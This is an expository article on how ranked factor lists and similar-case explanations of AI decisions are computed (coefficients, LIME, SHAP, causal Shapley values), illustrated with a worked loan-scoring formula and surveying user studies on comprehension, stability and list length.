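# Ranked factors and similar cases as explanations of AI decisions: how they are made and how people read them

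## What ranked factors and similar cases are, and what it means to understand them

Ranked factor lists and similar cases are two common ways of explaining a decision that a computer system has made or recommended. A ranked factor list names the inputs that counted most, ordered by an importance score. A similar-case explanation shows recorded cases that resemble the current one, usually with their outcomes. Both belong to explainable AI, the field that builds and tests ways to help people understand such systems.

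Both kinds of explanation also leave out most of the available information. A model can have hundreds of inputs and an archive can hold millions of records, but a screen has room for perhaps five factors or three cases. Some rule selects which ones appear, and readers draw conclusions from the selection, such as that the top factor matters most for everybody or that the cases shown are typical. Readers can rarely tell from the screen whether such conclusions are true.

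### One refused loan, explained twice

Take a bank that scores loan applicants for risk with a formula simple enough to check by hand:

risk score = constant + 0.5 × debt ratio + 3 × missed payments − 0.4 × years in job

The debt ratio is the percentage of monthly income that goes to repaying debts, the constant is the same for everyone, and a higher score means a worse risk. The bank refuses a loan to an applicant with a debt ratio of 40, two missed payments and six years in the job. To explain the refusal by factors, the bank needs a point of comparison, such as the average applicant. Each factor's contribution is the applicant's value minus the average, multiplied by the factor's weight. This is the amount by which the factor moved the applicant's score up or down.

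| Factor | Weight | Applicant | Average | Standard deviation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +0.5 | 40 | 30 | 4 | 0.5 × 10 = +5 |
| Missed payments | +3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 × 1 = +3 |
| Years in job | −0.4 | 6 | 11 | 10 | −0.4 × −5 = +2 |

The contributions add up to 10, so this applicant scores 10 points worse than average. Ranking the contributions gives a ranked factor list: debt ratio, missed payments, years in job. (A factor is any input that an explanation names, called a "feature" in the technical literature.) The bank can show every factor and calculate each contribution exactly because the model simply adds up three inputs. It can't do either for a large neural network, so it estimates the contributions with methods such as LIME and SHAP and limits the list to a fixed number of factors or to factors above a minimum score.

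The bank could instead show the records of, say, three similar past applicants who did get a loan. The first had a debt ratio of 41, two missed payments and five years in the job, and defaulted. The second had a debt ratio of 38, two missed payments and eight years in the job, and also defaulted. The third had a debt ratio of 39, one missed payment and six years in the job, and repaid in full. Software can find such cases by calculating which records are closest to the new applicant's, known as its nearest neighbours. This explanation gives no weights or ranking for the factors. The reader has to work out what the three have in common with the refused applicant, and what follows from it.

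Definitions of this second form differ on whether the cases are meant to support the system's conclusion. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, defines a similar example as one whose features are close to those of the case at hand, whatever the prediction for it. It distinguishes this from a typical example, which represents a given outcome, and from a counterfactual example, which is close to the case but has a different outcome. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) describes case-based explanations as using actual prior cases to give "compelling support for the system's conclusions". Under the *EUCA* definition, the borrower who repaid belongs among the cases shown. A designer who wants the cases to support the decision might leave that borrower out, and the applicant would then see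 only the two who defaulted.

Both explanations of the refusal are local, meaning that they concern one prediction. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all cases, and it can rank the same factors quite differently. One reasonable global score multiplies each factor's weight by its standard deviation, which measures how much applicants usually differ on that factor. Missed payments then come first with 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, followed by years in job with 4 and the debt ratio with 2. Both rankings are valid. They differ because most applicants have debt ratios near 30, so the debt ratio seldom separates them, but this applicant's is two and a half standard deviations above the average. A screen showing "main factor: debt ratio" doesn't indicate whether the ranking is local or global.

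### Why explanations get shortened

The usual defence of short explanations is that people give them to each other all the time. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and reported that people rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event and instead select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number. He illustrates this with a story that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave to experimental participants, in which a Mr. Jones dies when a truck hits his car as he drives home. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but a causal diagram of it has over 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant, and people mention only a handful.

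Which handful of causes people pick depends on what was unusual and on whose side they take. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to complete an "if only" sentence as a member of Mr. Jones's family. Those who had read that he took an unusual route tended to imagine a different route, and those who had read that he left early tended to imagine a different time. Participants who answered as the truck driver's family more often changed something the driver had done. Miller's other example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. "Faulty seals" is a better explanation than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although both were necessary, because every launch has oxygen and few have faulty seals. Scoring factors against the average has a similar effect, since a value that all applicants share contributes zero and goes to the bottom of the list.

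But the average is only one possible comparison. Miller's first finding is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the alternative they have in mind (called the foil) determines which causes are relevant. Suppose the refused applicant asks why a colleague got a loan and they didn't. The colleague also has a debt ratio of 40 and six years in the job, but no missed payments. Their scores differ by 3 × 2 = 6 points, all from missed payments, so the debt ratio doesn't explain the different outcomes, even though it is first on the bank's list.

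Research on human explanation supports keeping lists short more strongly than it supports any particular way of choosing what goes on them. A person explaining something can ask what the listener already knows and which comparison the listener wants, then choose reasons to fit. A list of the three factors with the largest contributions is made without that information, so it suits the listener only by luck.

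There is also evidence that leaving causes out makes explanations less helpful. Miller describes an experiment by Todd Kulesza and colleagues on song recommendations, which varied how correct the explanations were ("soundness") and how many of the underlying causes they included ("completeness"). Explanations high on both gave people the most accurate picture of the system but took more effort. Complete but partly incorrect explanations improved that picture more than correct but incomplete ones. Participants liked the correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for clarification most often when given them. A factor list with a cut-off is at best correct but incomplete. Kulesza's team concluded that explanations should be sound and complete and should not overwhelm people. Miller points out that the last principle conflicts with the other two.

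### From a medical expert system to "filter causes"

Scoring each piece of an explanation and showing only some of the pieces is a practice older than machine learning's present popularity. Expert systems were programs that reasoned with rules supplied by specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, could justify its advice on infections by citing the rules it had used, but these rules often omitted the causes that a novice would need. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, first published in 1982, Wallis and Shortliffe presented a prototype that adjusted the explanation to the reader.

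Their main example is a chain of eight concepts leading from hyperparathyroidism, an overactivity of the parathyroid glands, to kidney stones. Whoever built the system rated each concept for complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program showed users the concepts whose complexity lay between their expertise and a detail level, which was set by default two points above their expertise. It always included the first and last concepts in the chain, and it generated broader statements to fill the gaps where concepts were left out.

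A user with expertise 3 therefore saw concepts with complexity ratings of 3 to 5, which gave a two-step explanation: high blood calcium causes the stones, and the glands cause the high blood calcium. Asking for more detail raised the upper limit to 7 and added bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. For a user with expertise 6, the range was 6 to 8. Explanations also included any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise, regardless of complexity. This user therefore still saw high blood calcium, which had an importance of 8, although its complexity of 3 would otherwise have made it too elementary to include.

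Wallis and Shortliffe's system already had much of a modern filtered explanation, with a score for each element, a threshold and a control for the user. They also discussed limiting the number of steps, but did not implement it. Unlike modern scores, their importance ratings were a person's judgement of what mattered for understanding the subject, not a calculation from the program's behaviour. They listed calculating the ratings automatically as a topic for future research. Another difference is that the ratings decided only whether a concept appeared. The concepts were listed in causal order, so readers would not mistake the first line for the most important one.

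This kind of selection was unusual for a long time. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, Nunes and Jannach reviewed 217 studies of explanations in advice-giving software, which they found by searching four databases in August 2016. Of these studies, 190 proposed a technique or described a tool. Among those 190, 104 gave the user a trace of the system's reasoning, but only 29 showed which inputs had decided the advice, 25 showed the decisive features of the recommended option, and 7 pointed to similar alternatives from the past.

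*Toolkit to support intelligibility in context-aware applications* (Lim and Dey, 2010) describes a toolkit for adding explanations to programs that respond to things like location or activity. The toolkit has separate parts for generating an explanation, shortening it and displaying it. This separation is useful for thinking about ranked lists too, because a list can go wrong when it is shortened, even if every contribution behind it is correct.

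In *Why these Explanations?*, Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019) named three goals that explanations might serve, which were to "filter causes", "generalize and learn", and "predict and control". They took the idea of filtering causes from Miller and saw three ways to do it. Users can scan the input values for anything odd, look at how much the system attributes to each factor, or compare the actual outcome with the one they expected. They put similar cases under the second goal, because users can reason by analogy from them about how the system treats cases of a certain kind. They knew of no explanation based on factor contributions that would serve prediction and control, and called this "a big gap". Their paper argues from theory, and Jin and colleagues objected that it lacks evidence from user studies for the links between goals and kinds of explanation. Still, matching factor lists and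 similar cases to different goals gives a reason to expect that they will do well on different tests.

### What counts as understanding

The choice of test therefore matters, but researchers have not agreed on one. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found no consensus in the literature on what user comprehension is. Studies that report better "understanding" have measured at least four different things.

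The most basic kind of understanding is reading the display correctly. Someone with this understanding can look at the loan list and say which factor raised the score most, and whether six years in the job counted for or against the applicant. It counted against, because the average is eleven. Both answers are on the screen, so if people get them wrong, the problem is probably in the wording or the drawing.

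Predicting the model's output is harder. Suppose a reader is asked whether a new applicant, with a debt ratio of 34, four missed payments and six years in the job, will score higher or lower than the previous one. Someone who has read the list correctly and learned that the debt ratio is the main factor will probably answer "lower". The score is actually higher, at 13 points above average compared with 10, because two more missed payments add 6 points and the lower debt ratio takes off only 3. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend something to a whole group, used a similar test. Participants saw a text explanation, a graphical one or none, and the study measured their objective understanding by their accuracy on six questions, which included choosing the right recommendation in a new scenario.

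A reader may also need to know what the explanation leaves out. The loan list doesn't show how the bank ranks factors for other people, or how far the debt ratio must fall before the bank says yes. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested the ability to recognise such gaps separately from the ability to read the explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) has since separated understanding the model from understanding the explanation, and counts recognising what the explanation leaves unspecified as part of the second. A user can get full marks on an ordinary reading test and still draw the wrong conclusion. The paper describes one who correctly picks out the largest contributions but then wrongly concludes that a factor with a negative contribution should go up to improve the outcome.

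Researchers also measure whether people feel they have understood, by asking them. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* had participants rate statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave" before and after the six questions, and used only the later ratings in its analysis. The timing matters because Michael Chromik and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test of it, as Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recount in *Beyond Satisfaction*.

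Ratings are easy to collect and remain common. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at explanation charts with and without an added explanation written by a language model. The addition raised perceived understanding by an estimated 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.43) and perceived trust by 0.26. These ratings don't show whether the addition helped anyone read the charts better.

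An experiment by Shymanski and colleagues shows that feeling you understand something can differ from understanding it. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for claiming US Social Security pensions in ten practice scenarios, then in ten test scenarios without help. During practice, a third of the participants got no explanations, a third got useful ones, and a third got "placebic" ones, which looked like explanations but contained no new information. People found the useful and placebic explanations equally satisfying. In the test, the group that had received useful explanations made smaller errors than the placebic group and earned higher bonuses than either other group. Its errors were also smaller than those of the group without explanations, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the result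 concerns satisfaction ratings and does not show how well ranked lists work.

Trust is also an unreliable measure of understanding. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) measured comprehension and trust separately for several kinds of chart explaining biased loan models, and found that trust was lower for the charts people understood better. Lower trust is appropriate when a model is biased, but a study that counted trust as success would have favoured the charts people understood least.

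None of these measures captures the quality of the decisions people go on to make. In the pension experiment, a calculator's answer counted as correct, so learning to predict the system was the same as learning to decide well. In most real uses the system is sometimes wrong, so someone can predict it well and still decide badly. A loan officer who follows every recommendation will be exactly as accurate as the system without understanding any of it, and will repeat all its errors, which is overreliance. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) treated it as a hypothesis, "not to be taken for granted", that good performance reveals a good understanding of the system.

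*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations close to similar cases and ranked factors. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI that was right three times in four judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Each explanation showed either four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, participants had to predict the AI's answer, and they trusted and preferred the similar plates. In another, they had to judge the meals themselves with the AI's help. There they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they were better at noticing the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates.

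## How factors are scored and put in order

A program must score each factor before ranking them, and several scoring methods are common. Four reasonable methods, applied to the bank's loan formula, rank the same three factors in four different orders.

### Coefficients and LIME

The simplest score is the coefficient, the number that multiplies a factor in the formula. If that factor goes up by one unit and the others stay the same, the risk score changes by this number. If we ignore the minus sign, missed payments come first with 3, then the debt ratio with 0.5 and years in job with 0.4.

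This order depends on the units. If the bank wrote the debt ratio as a fraction, 0.40 instead of 40, the ratio's coefficient would become 50 and it would move to the top of the list, even though every applicant's score would stay the same. The coefficient for missed payments shows how one more missed payment would change the score, but coefficients are a poor measure of which factor mattered most, because one more missed payment is a much bigger change than one more percentage point of debt.

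Large models have no single coefficient for each factor. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which produces a substitute. LIME makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula, limited to a fixed number of factors, to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they describe how the model's output responds to small changes in this case.

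Such a list can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. But LIME showed that one prediction was based on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

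For tabular data, such as loan applications, LIME's standard software first divides each factor's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the cases. It then scores statements like "debt ratio above 33" instead of the debt ratio itself. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) works out what these scores approach as the number of altered copies grows. On a linear model, each score is proportional to the factor's coefficient, and a factor that the model ignores gets zero apart from sampling noise. But the applicant's values affect the scores only through the bins they fall in. Applicants with debt ratios of 40 and 60 could get identical explanations, while a tiny change that crosses a bin boundary could produce a completely different one.

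The multiplier between coefficient and score also varies from factor to factor. In the simplified version of LIME that *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analysed, it depended on scaling parameters and on the case. LIME can therefore rank the factors of a linear model differently from the model's coefficients. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) point out in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that there is still a choice of how to order the factors after the formula is fitted. A program can order them by coefficient times observed value, or by how early each one enters the formula as the program loosens the limit on the formula's size.

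### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the difference between this prediction and the average one, and divides that difference among the factors. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had devised it in 1953 to share a group's gains among its members. The contribution of factor i is

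φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of factors and S is any set of factors that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest are unknown. The second bracket is therefore what factor i adds to the expected output when the factors in S are already known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i. With three factors, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S holds one factor and 1/3 when S holds both of the others. The sum includes every set S that leaves out i.

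In the loan formula, the order makes no difference, because replacing the average debt ratio with 40 adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 points whether or not the other values are known. SHAP then reduces to weight × (value − average), the same calculation that produced the bank's original list. Lundberg and Lee derive this for linear models, assuming the factors are independent.

In SHAP, the average prediction plus the contributions of all the factors always equals the prediction for the case. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy, and they proved that only Shapley's rule combines it with two other properties. The first is that a missing factor must score zero. The second is that if a model changes so that a factor's effect grows or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, that factor's score must not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three properties.

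The rule takes a lot of computation to apply, because the number of sets doubles with each added factor. A model with 20 factors has more than 500,000 sets for each factor. An exact shortcut exists for models built from decision trees. For other models, the software usually tries a sample of the sets and fills in the unknown factors from a sample of past cases, so the ranking depends partly on chance.

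### Global importance and causal effects

The bank's global score for a factor is its coefficient times the standard deviation of its values, which measures how far the factor separates applicants. Goldwasser and Hooker list other scores for models without coefficients. One averages a factor's absolute SHAP contributions over many cases. Another, permutation importance, shuffles a factor's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions get. A third, leave-one-covariate-out, retrains the model without the factor and again measures how much worse the predictions get.

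These global scores can differ sharply. Suppose the bank's file contained the debt ratio twice, from two credit agencies, and the formula used only the first column. Shuffling that column would spoil many predictions, but retraining without it would not reduce accuracy, because the second column could replace it. Shuffling measures how much this model depends on the column, while retraining measures how much accuracy the bank would lose without it.

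None of these scores accounts for how the factors affect each other. Suppose that each extra year in a job prevents 0.1 missed payments. Being five years below average then worsens the applicant's score both directly and by adding half a missed payment. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) calls an effect indirect if it flows through other variables and direct if it does not. The direct effect here is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. The indirect effect, at 3 points per missed payment, is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. Bringing years in job up to the average would therefore take 3.5 points off the score, compared with 5 for the debt ratio and 3 for missed payments.

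| Score | What it measures | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Years in job | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | Effect of one more unit | 0.5 | 3 | 0.4 | Missed payments, debt, job |
| SHAP contribution | Share of this applicant's distance from the average | 5 | 3 | 2 | Debt, missed payments, job |
| Coefficient × standard deviation | How far the factor separates applicants | 2 | 4.5 | 4 | Missed payments, job, debt |
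| Total causal effect | Drop in score if the factor moved to its average | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | Debt, job, missed payments |

The causal effects add up to 11.5 instead of 10 because the half payment is counted under both years in job and missed payments. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) removes the double count by applying Shapley's averaging to the results of setting factors to chosen values (interventions). For this applicant, it would give 5 for the debt ratio, 2.75 for years in job and 2.25 for missed payments. These scores keep the causal order and add up to 10.

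A causal ranking needs a causal graph, a diagram of the factors with arrows from causes to effects. The loan formula doesn't contain one. If missed payments made people lose their jobs, the arrow would point from missed payments to job loss instead, and missed payments would get the extra credit.

### What an order leaves out

Programs usually rank contributions by size, regardless of sign. If the applicant had spent 20 years in the job instead of 6, the contribution from years in job would be −0.4 × 9 = −3.6, and the order would be debt ratio, years in job, missed payments. Years in job would then count in the applicant's favour, on a list that appears to explain a bad score.

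A ranked list also hides the gaps between scores. Contributions of 5, 3 and 2 produce the same list as 50, 3 and 2, and a near tie looks the same as a large lead. In the global ranking, missed payments score 4.5 and years in job scores 4. If the standard deviation of missed payments were 1.3 instead of 1.5, their score would be 3.9 and they would rank below years in job. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes a partial order for such cases, which places two factors above a third without ranking the two against each other.

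An order also hides interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose the bank adds a penalty of 4 points for anyone with both a debt ratio above 35 and at least two missed payments. If SHAP compares the applicant with a single one who is average in everything, it splits the penalty equally between the two factors. The contributions become 7, 5 and 2, which leaves the order unchanged. Cutting the debt ratio to 30 would remove 9 points, because the whole penalty goes once either condition fails, but a reader who saw the contributions as well as the order might expect it to remove only 7.

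### How correlated factors share credit

Factors that carry much the same information are harder to score, because SHAP has to fill in values for the ones it treats as unknown. The marginal version, also called interventional, draws these values from past applicants in general. The conditional version draws them from applicants who match the known values. In the file with two identical debt columns, only one of which the formula uses, marginal SHAP gives the used column 5 points and the unused one 0. Under conditional SHAP, each column gets 2.5 because either one reveals the other's value, and missed payments become the top factor with 3.

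Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a similar two-variable example and concluded that the conditional version is wrong because it gives credit to an input that the program doesn't use. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectations are the correct quantity.

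The marginal version also has a drawback, because it runs the model on implausible cases, such as an applicant whose two debt columns contradict each other. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the assumptions behind these scores, Sarpong and Commey (2026) object that a model's output for such cases is extrapolation. For tabular data, they still recommend reporting the marginal version by default, and discussing the conditional version where the correlation is structural, for example when one column is calculated from another.

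Retraining raises a problem that neither version solves. Coefficients of 0.5 and 0 on the two debt columns give the same predictions as 0 and 0.5, and chance in the training can decide which pair the bank gets. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that in such cases no ranking can be faithful (reflect the model), stable (stay the same after retraining) and complete (put every factor in order) all at once. Suppose one good model relies more on factor A and an equally good one relies more on factor B. A faithful ranking has to put A first for one model and B first for the other, a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both, and a complete ranking cannot declare a tie.

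Caraker and colleagues give the example of income and the debt-to-income ratio, which typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. Over 20 retrainings, each can be the top SHAP factor about half the time. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie between interchangeable factors, which means the ranking is no longer complete. The ranking for one fixed model can still be definite, but the proof gives a reason not to treat it as a fact about lending in general.

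### The disagreement problem

Practitioners had seen conflicting lists long before this proof. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. All but one said that scores were not comparable between methods. They instead compared the top five or ten factors, their order and their signs.

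Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement is the number of factors that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. Rank agreement counts only the factors that also hold the same position in both. Stricter versions also require the same sign. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of factors that both methods put in the same order. For the loan, the coefficient list and the SHAP list have the same top two factors in opposite order, so with k = 2 their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0. Their pairwise rank agreement is two thirds.

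The team compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, has seven factors about criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning the two orders were closer to reversed than to identical. Feature agreement for the top five was higher, but it cannot fall below 0.6 because any two lists of five out of seven factors share at least three. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 factors about 1,000 loan applicants. For news articles, where each word is a factor, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well when both scored the same regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

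In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose SHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one list fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky when checking whether the model has sensible reasons, because a list that reveals a flaw will look wrong. Of the 14 participants who had seen explanations disagree in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two proposed measuring how closely each explanation matched the model.

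Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, as the four loan rankings do. Sarpong and Commey argue that two methods disagree in substance only if they explain the same output using the same factors, use the same comparison, treat unknown values the same way, and have little sampling error. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreement to how a method fills in missing factors and handles interactions. An expert who can look up the settings can check for these differences, but an applicant who gets a single list cannot.

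### How stable a rank is

Ranked lists can differ between runs even when all the settings match. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same model and the same case, changing only the random draws. In their example, where a model refuses a loan with high confidence, the top factors were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

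Hwang and colleagues used 100 background cases to fill in unknown values, the number used in SHAP's own tutorials. Across four datasets, they found that the top factors changed substantially between runs, sometimes including the first, even for confident predictions. The usual numerical distance between two sets of scores could be small even when the top factors had changed. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explanation on small datasets, and less on large ones. Repeated runs would reveal the problem, but one run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Switching methods may not help, because *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP's rankings the most stable of those it tested.

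Goldwasser and Hooker treat each score as an estimate with a margin of error. In the simplest case, their test for whether factor i really outranks factor j uses

Z = (φᵢ − φⱼ) / √(σᵢ²/nᵢ + σⱼ²/nⱼ)

where σ² is the variance of the samples behind a score and n is their number. A large Z means that the gap is too big to put down to sampling. The program works down the list and stops at the first factor that it cannot separate from those below. On German Credit, with a permitted error rate of 5%, it could not confirm even the top factor for more than a quarter of the 30 cases tested. At the other extreme, it confirmed the first six places for one case. The formula also shows why near ties are expensive, since halving the gap means taking four times as many samples.

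A rank that passes this test can still change when the bank retrains its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained a model of credit card default 100 times and ranked its factors globally. The top factor came first 96 times and second 4 times. One factor in the middle, the repayment status for a single month, took 25 ranks between 15 and 61. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern after sorting numerical inputs into bins. With three bins of equal width, about 5% of SHAP's total attribution moved between factors, which reordered the middle of the list but not the top.

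However, the top of a list can also be unstable. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained several kinds of model with 47 factors and compared pairs of their top-five lists, dividing the number of factors the two lists shared by the number of distinct factors across both. Two kinds of tree-based model averaged 0.80 and 0.76. A neural network averaged 0.38, which corresponds to sharing two or three factors out of five. Correlations over all 47 factors were only 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree-based models, because factors with almost no importance kept swapping places at the bottom.

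Models that make the same predictions can rank factors differently. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), 35.4% of model pairs that agreed on predictions had a rank correlation below 0.5. That share is uncertain by 31 percentage points either way because it varied so much between datasets. It was above 60% for a text dataset with 856 factors and below 20% for a banknote dataset with four.

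### When a ranking can be read causally

People readily take "main factor: debt ratio" as a statement about causes. Whether they are right depends on which effect they have in mind.

Janzing and colleagues defend a causal reading of marginal SHAP values as explanations of the program's own output. A program's inputs cause its output, so no other causal knowledge is needed to calculate the expected output when someone sets some inputs to chosen values and draws the rest from their usual joint distribution. That expected output is the marginal expectation that marginal SHAP uses. The researchers distinguish the number entered into the program from the person's actual characteristic, and they assume nothing about how those characteristics affect one another. Marginal SHAP values therefore describe how the inputs cause the score to differ from a stated average, with the difference divided among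 them by Shapley's rule.

Sarpong and Commey are more restrictive. They list claims from published applied papers that no standard method supports without strong extra assumptions. One is that adding one unit to a factor would change the prediction by the amount of the factor's contribution. This is false even for the loan formula, where the debt ratio contributes 5 points but one more unit adds 0.5. Another is that a factor "caused the prediction". They describe Janzing and colleagues' causal reading as depending on a correct causal graph, but the original argument doesn't need one if the claim is only about the program's output.

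Advising the applicant requires a causal graph. Five more years in the job would lower the score by 2 points if nothing else changed, but by 3.5 points if steady work also prevents missed payments. According to *Causal Shapley Values*, marginal SHAP can represent only the direct effect, so choosing between the two figures takes outside knowledge of how jobs affect payments.

Claims about what causes people to default are harder still to justify. The model would have to capture how default really depends on the factors, and the analyst would have to rule out hidden causes that affect both the factors and default. Garreau and von Luxburg recall a model for predicting death from pneumonia that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, probably because those patients had received the quickest treatment. A factor list showing that asthma lowered the model's score would describe the model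 correctly. But a hospital that took this to mean that asthma protects people, and treated those patients less urgently, would put them in danger.

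## How many factors are shown, and what is left out

After a program ranks the factors, it shows only those above a cut-off. The cut-off can be a fixed number of factors, such as the top three, or a minimum score, such as a contribution of at least 1 point, and some systems let users change it. A fixed number keeps every explanation the same length, so it can include trivial factors for one applicant and leave out important ones for another. A minimum score lets the number of factors vary with the case, but the list can run to thirty lines or be empty.

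Either rule can hide much of what decided a case. Suppose the bank adds twelve details about how people use their current accounts to its loan formula, and each one adds 0.6 points to the refused applicant's score. The debt ratio, missed payments and years in job still contribute 5, 3 and 2 points, so the applicant is now 17.2 points worse than average. A top-three rule and a 1-point minimum both give the same three-line list as before. But the twelve hidden factors together contribute 7.2 points, more than the debt ratio does. If the applicant brought all three listed factors to the average, the score would still be 7.2 points worse than average.

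The hidden factors can also partly offset the ones shown. If each of the twelve offset 0.6 points, the applicant would be only 2.8 points worse than average, but the list would still show three reasons adding up to 10.

A bank could instead keep adding factors until they cover a chosen share of the total. Covering 80% of the 17.2 points would take ten factors, which is a long list. The bank could shorten it by ending with the line "twelve other factors: +7.2", which would also tell the applicant that the list is incomplete. It could also treat the twelve details as one factor called "use of current account", which would then go to the top of the list. What a cut-off leaves out therefore depends partly on how finely the inputs were divided before scoring.

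### Two factors or eight

Lists of factors are usually shortened on the grounds that people can't use long ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either all eight facts or only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and participants saw either its coefficients or a "black box". The researchers built the models and picked the apartments so that both models almost always gave the same prices. Any difference between groups therefore came from the presentation.

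The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups and 250 with no model. Participants tried to guess each of the model's predictions before seeing it. Those who saw two coefficients guessed best, and those who saw eight guessed worst, behind even people who saw none. The gap between the best and worst groups was $129,000, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. However, the group that saw two coefficients did not follow the model significantly more closely than the group that used an eight-factor model without seeing its coefficients (p = 0.5), although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

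The last apartment tested whether people would notice a mistake by the model. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model valued it at $1.5 million because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the model's coefficients gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who used the model as a black box. The group that saw two coefficients estimated $1.48 million on average. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

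In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, which had 800 participants, people who saw the coefficients again did worse, unless a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suggest that the extra detail on the screen drew attention away from the apartment. The number of factors seemed to matter little for spotting mistakes, so the researchers used only the two-factor model in the last experiment.

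Going from eight factors to two made the model much easier to predict but did little to help people catch its errors. The two-factor model used only those two factors, whereas someone who sees the top two factors of an eight-factor model has to guess how the other six affect its output. The experiments didn't test that case, so they support building small models more directly than they support showing short lists of factors from large ones.

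### What length people prefer

When asked, people often want to see more than the minimum number of factors. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, had 216 people choose between pairs of explanations for online ads and refused loans. They preferred six factors to three in both settings. A second study with 960 people found the same preference for granted and refused mortgages and for approved laptop loans, but no significant difference for refused laptop loans. Participants chose on behalf of a fictional customer, so their own preferences after a real refusal might differ.

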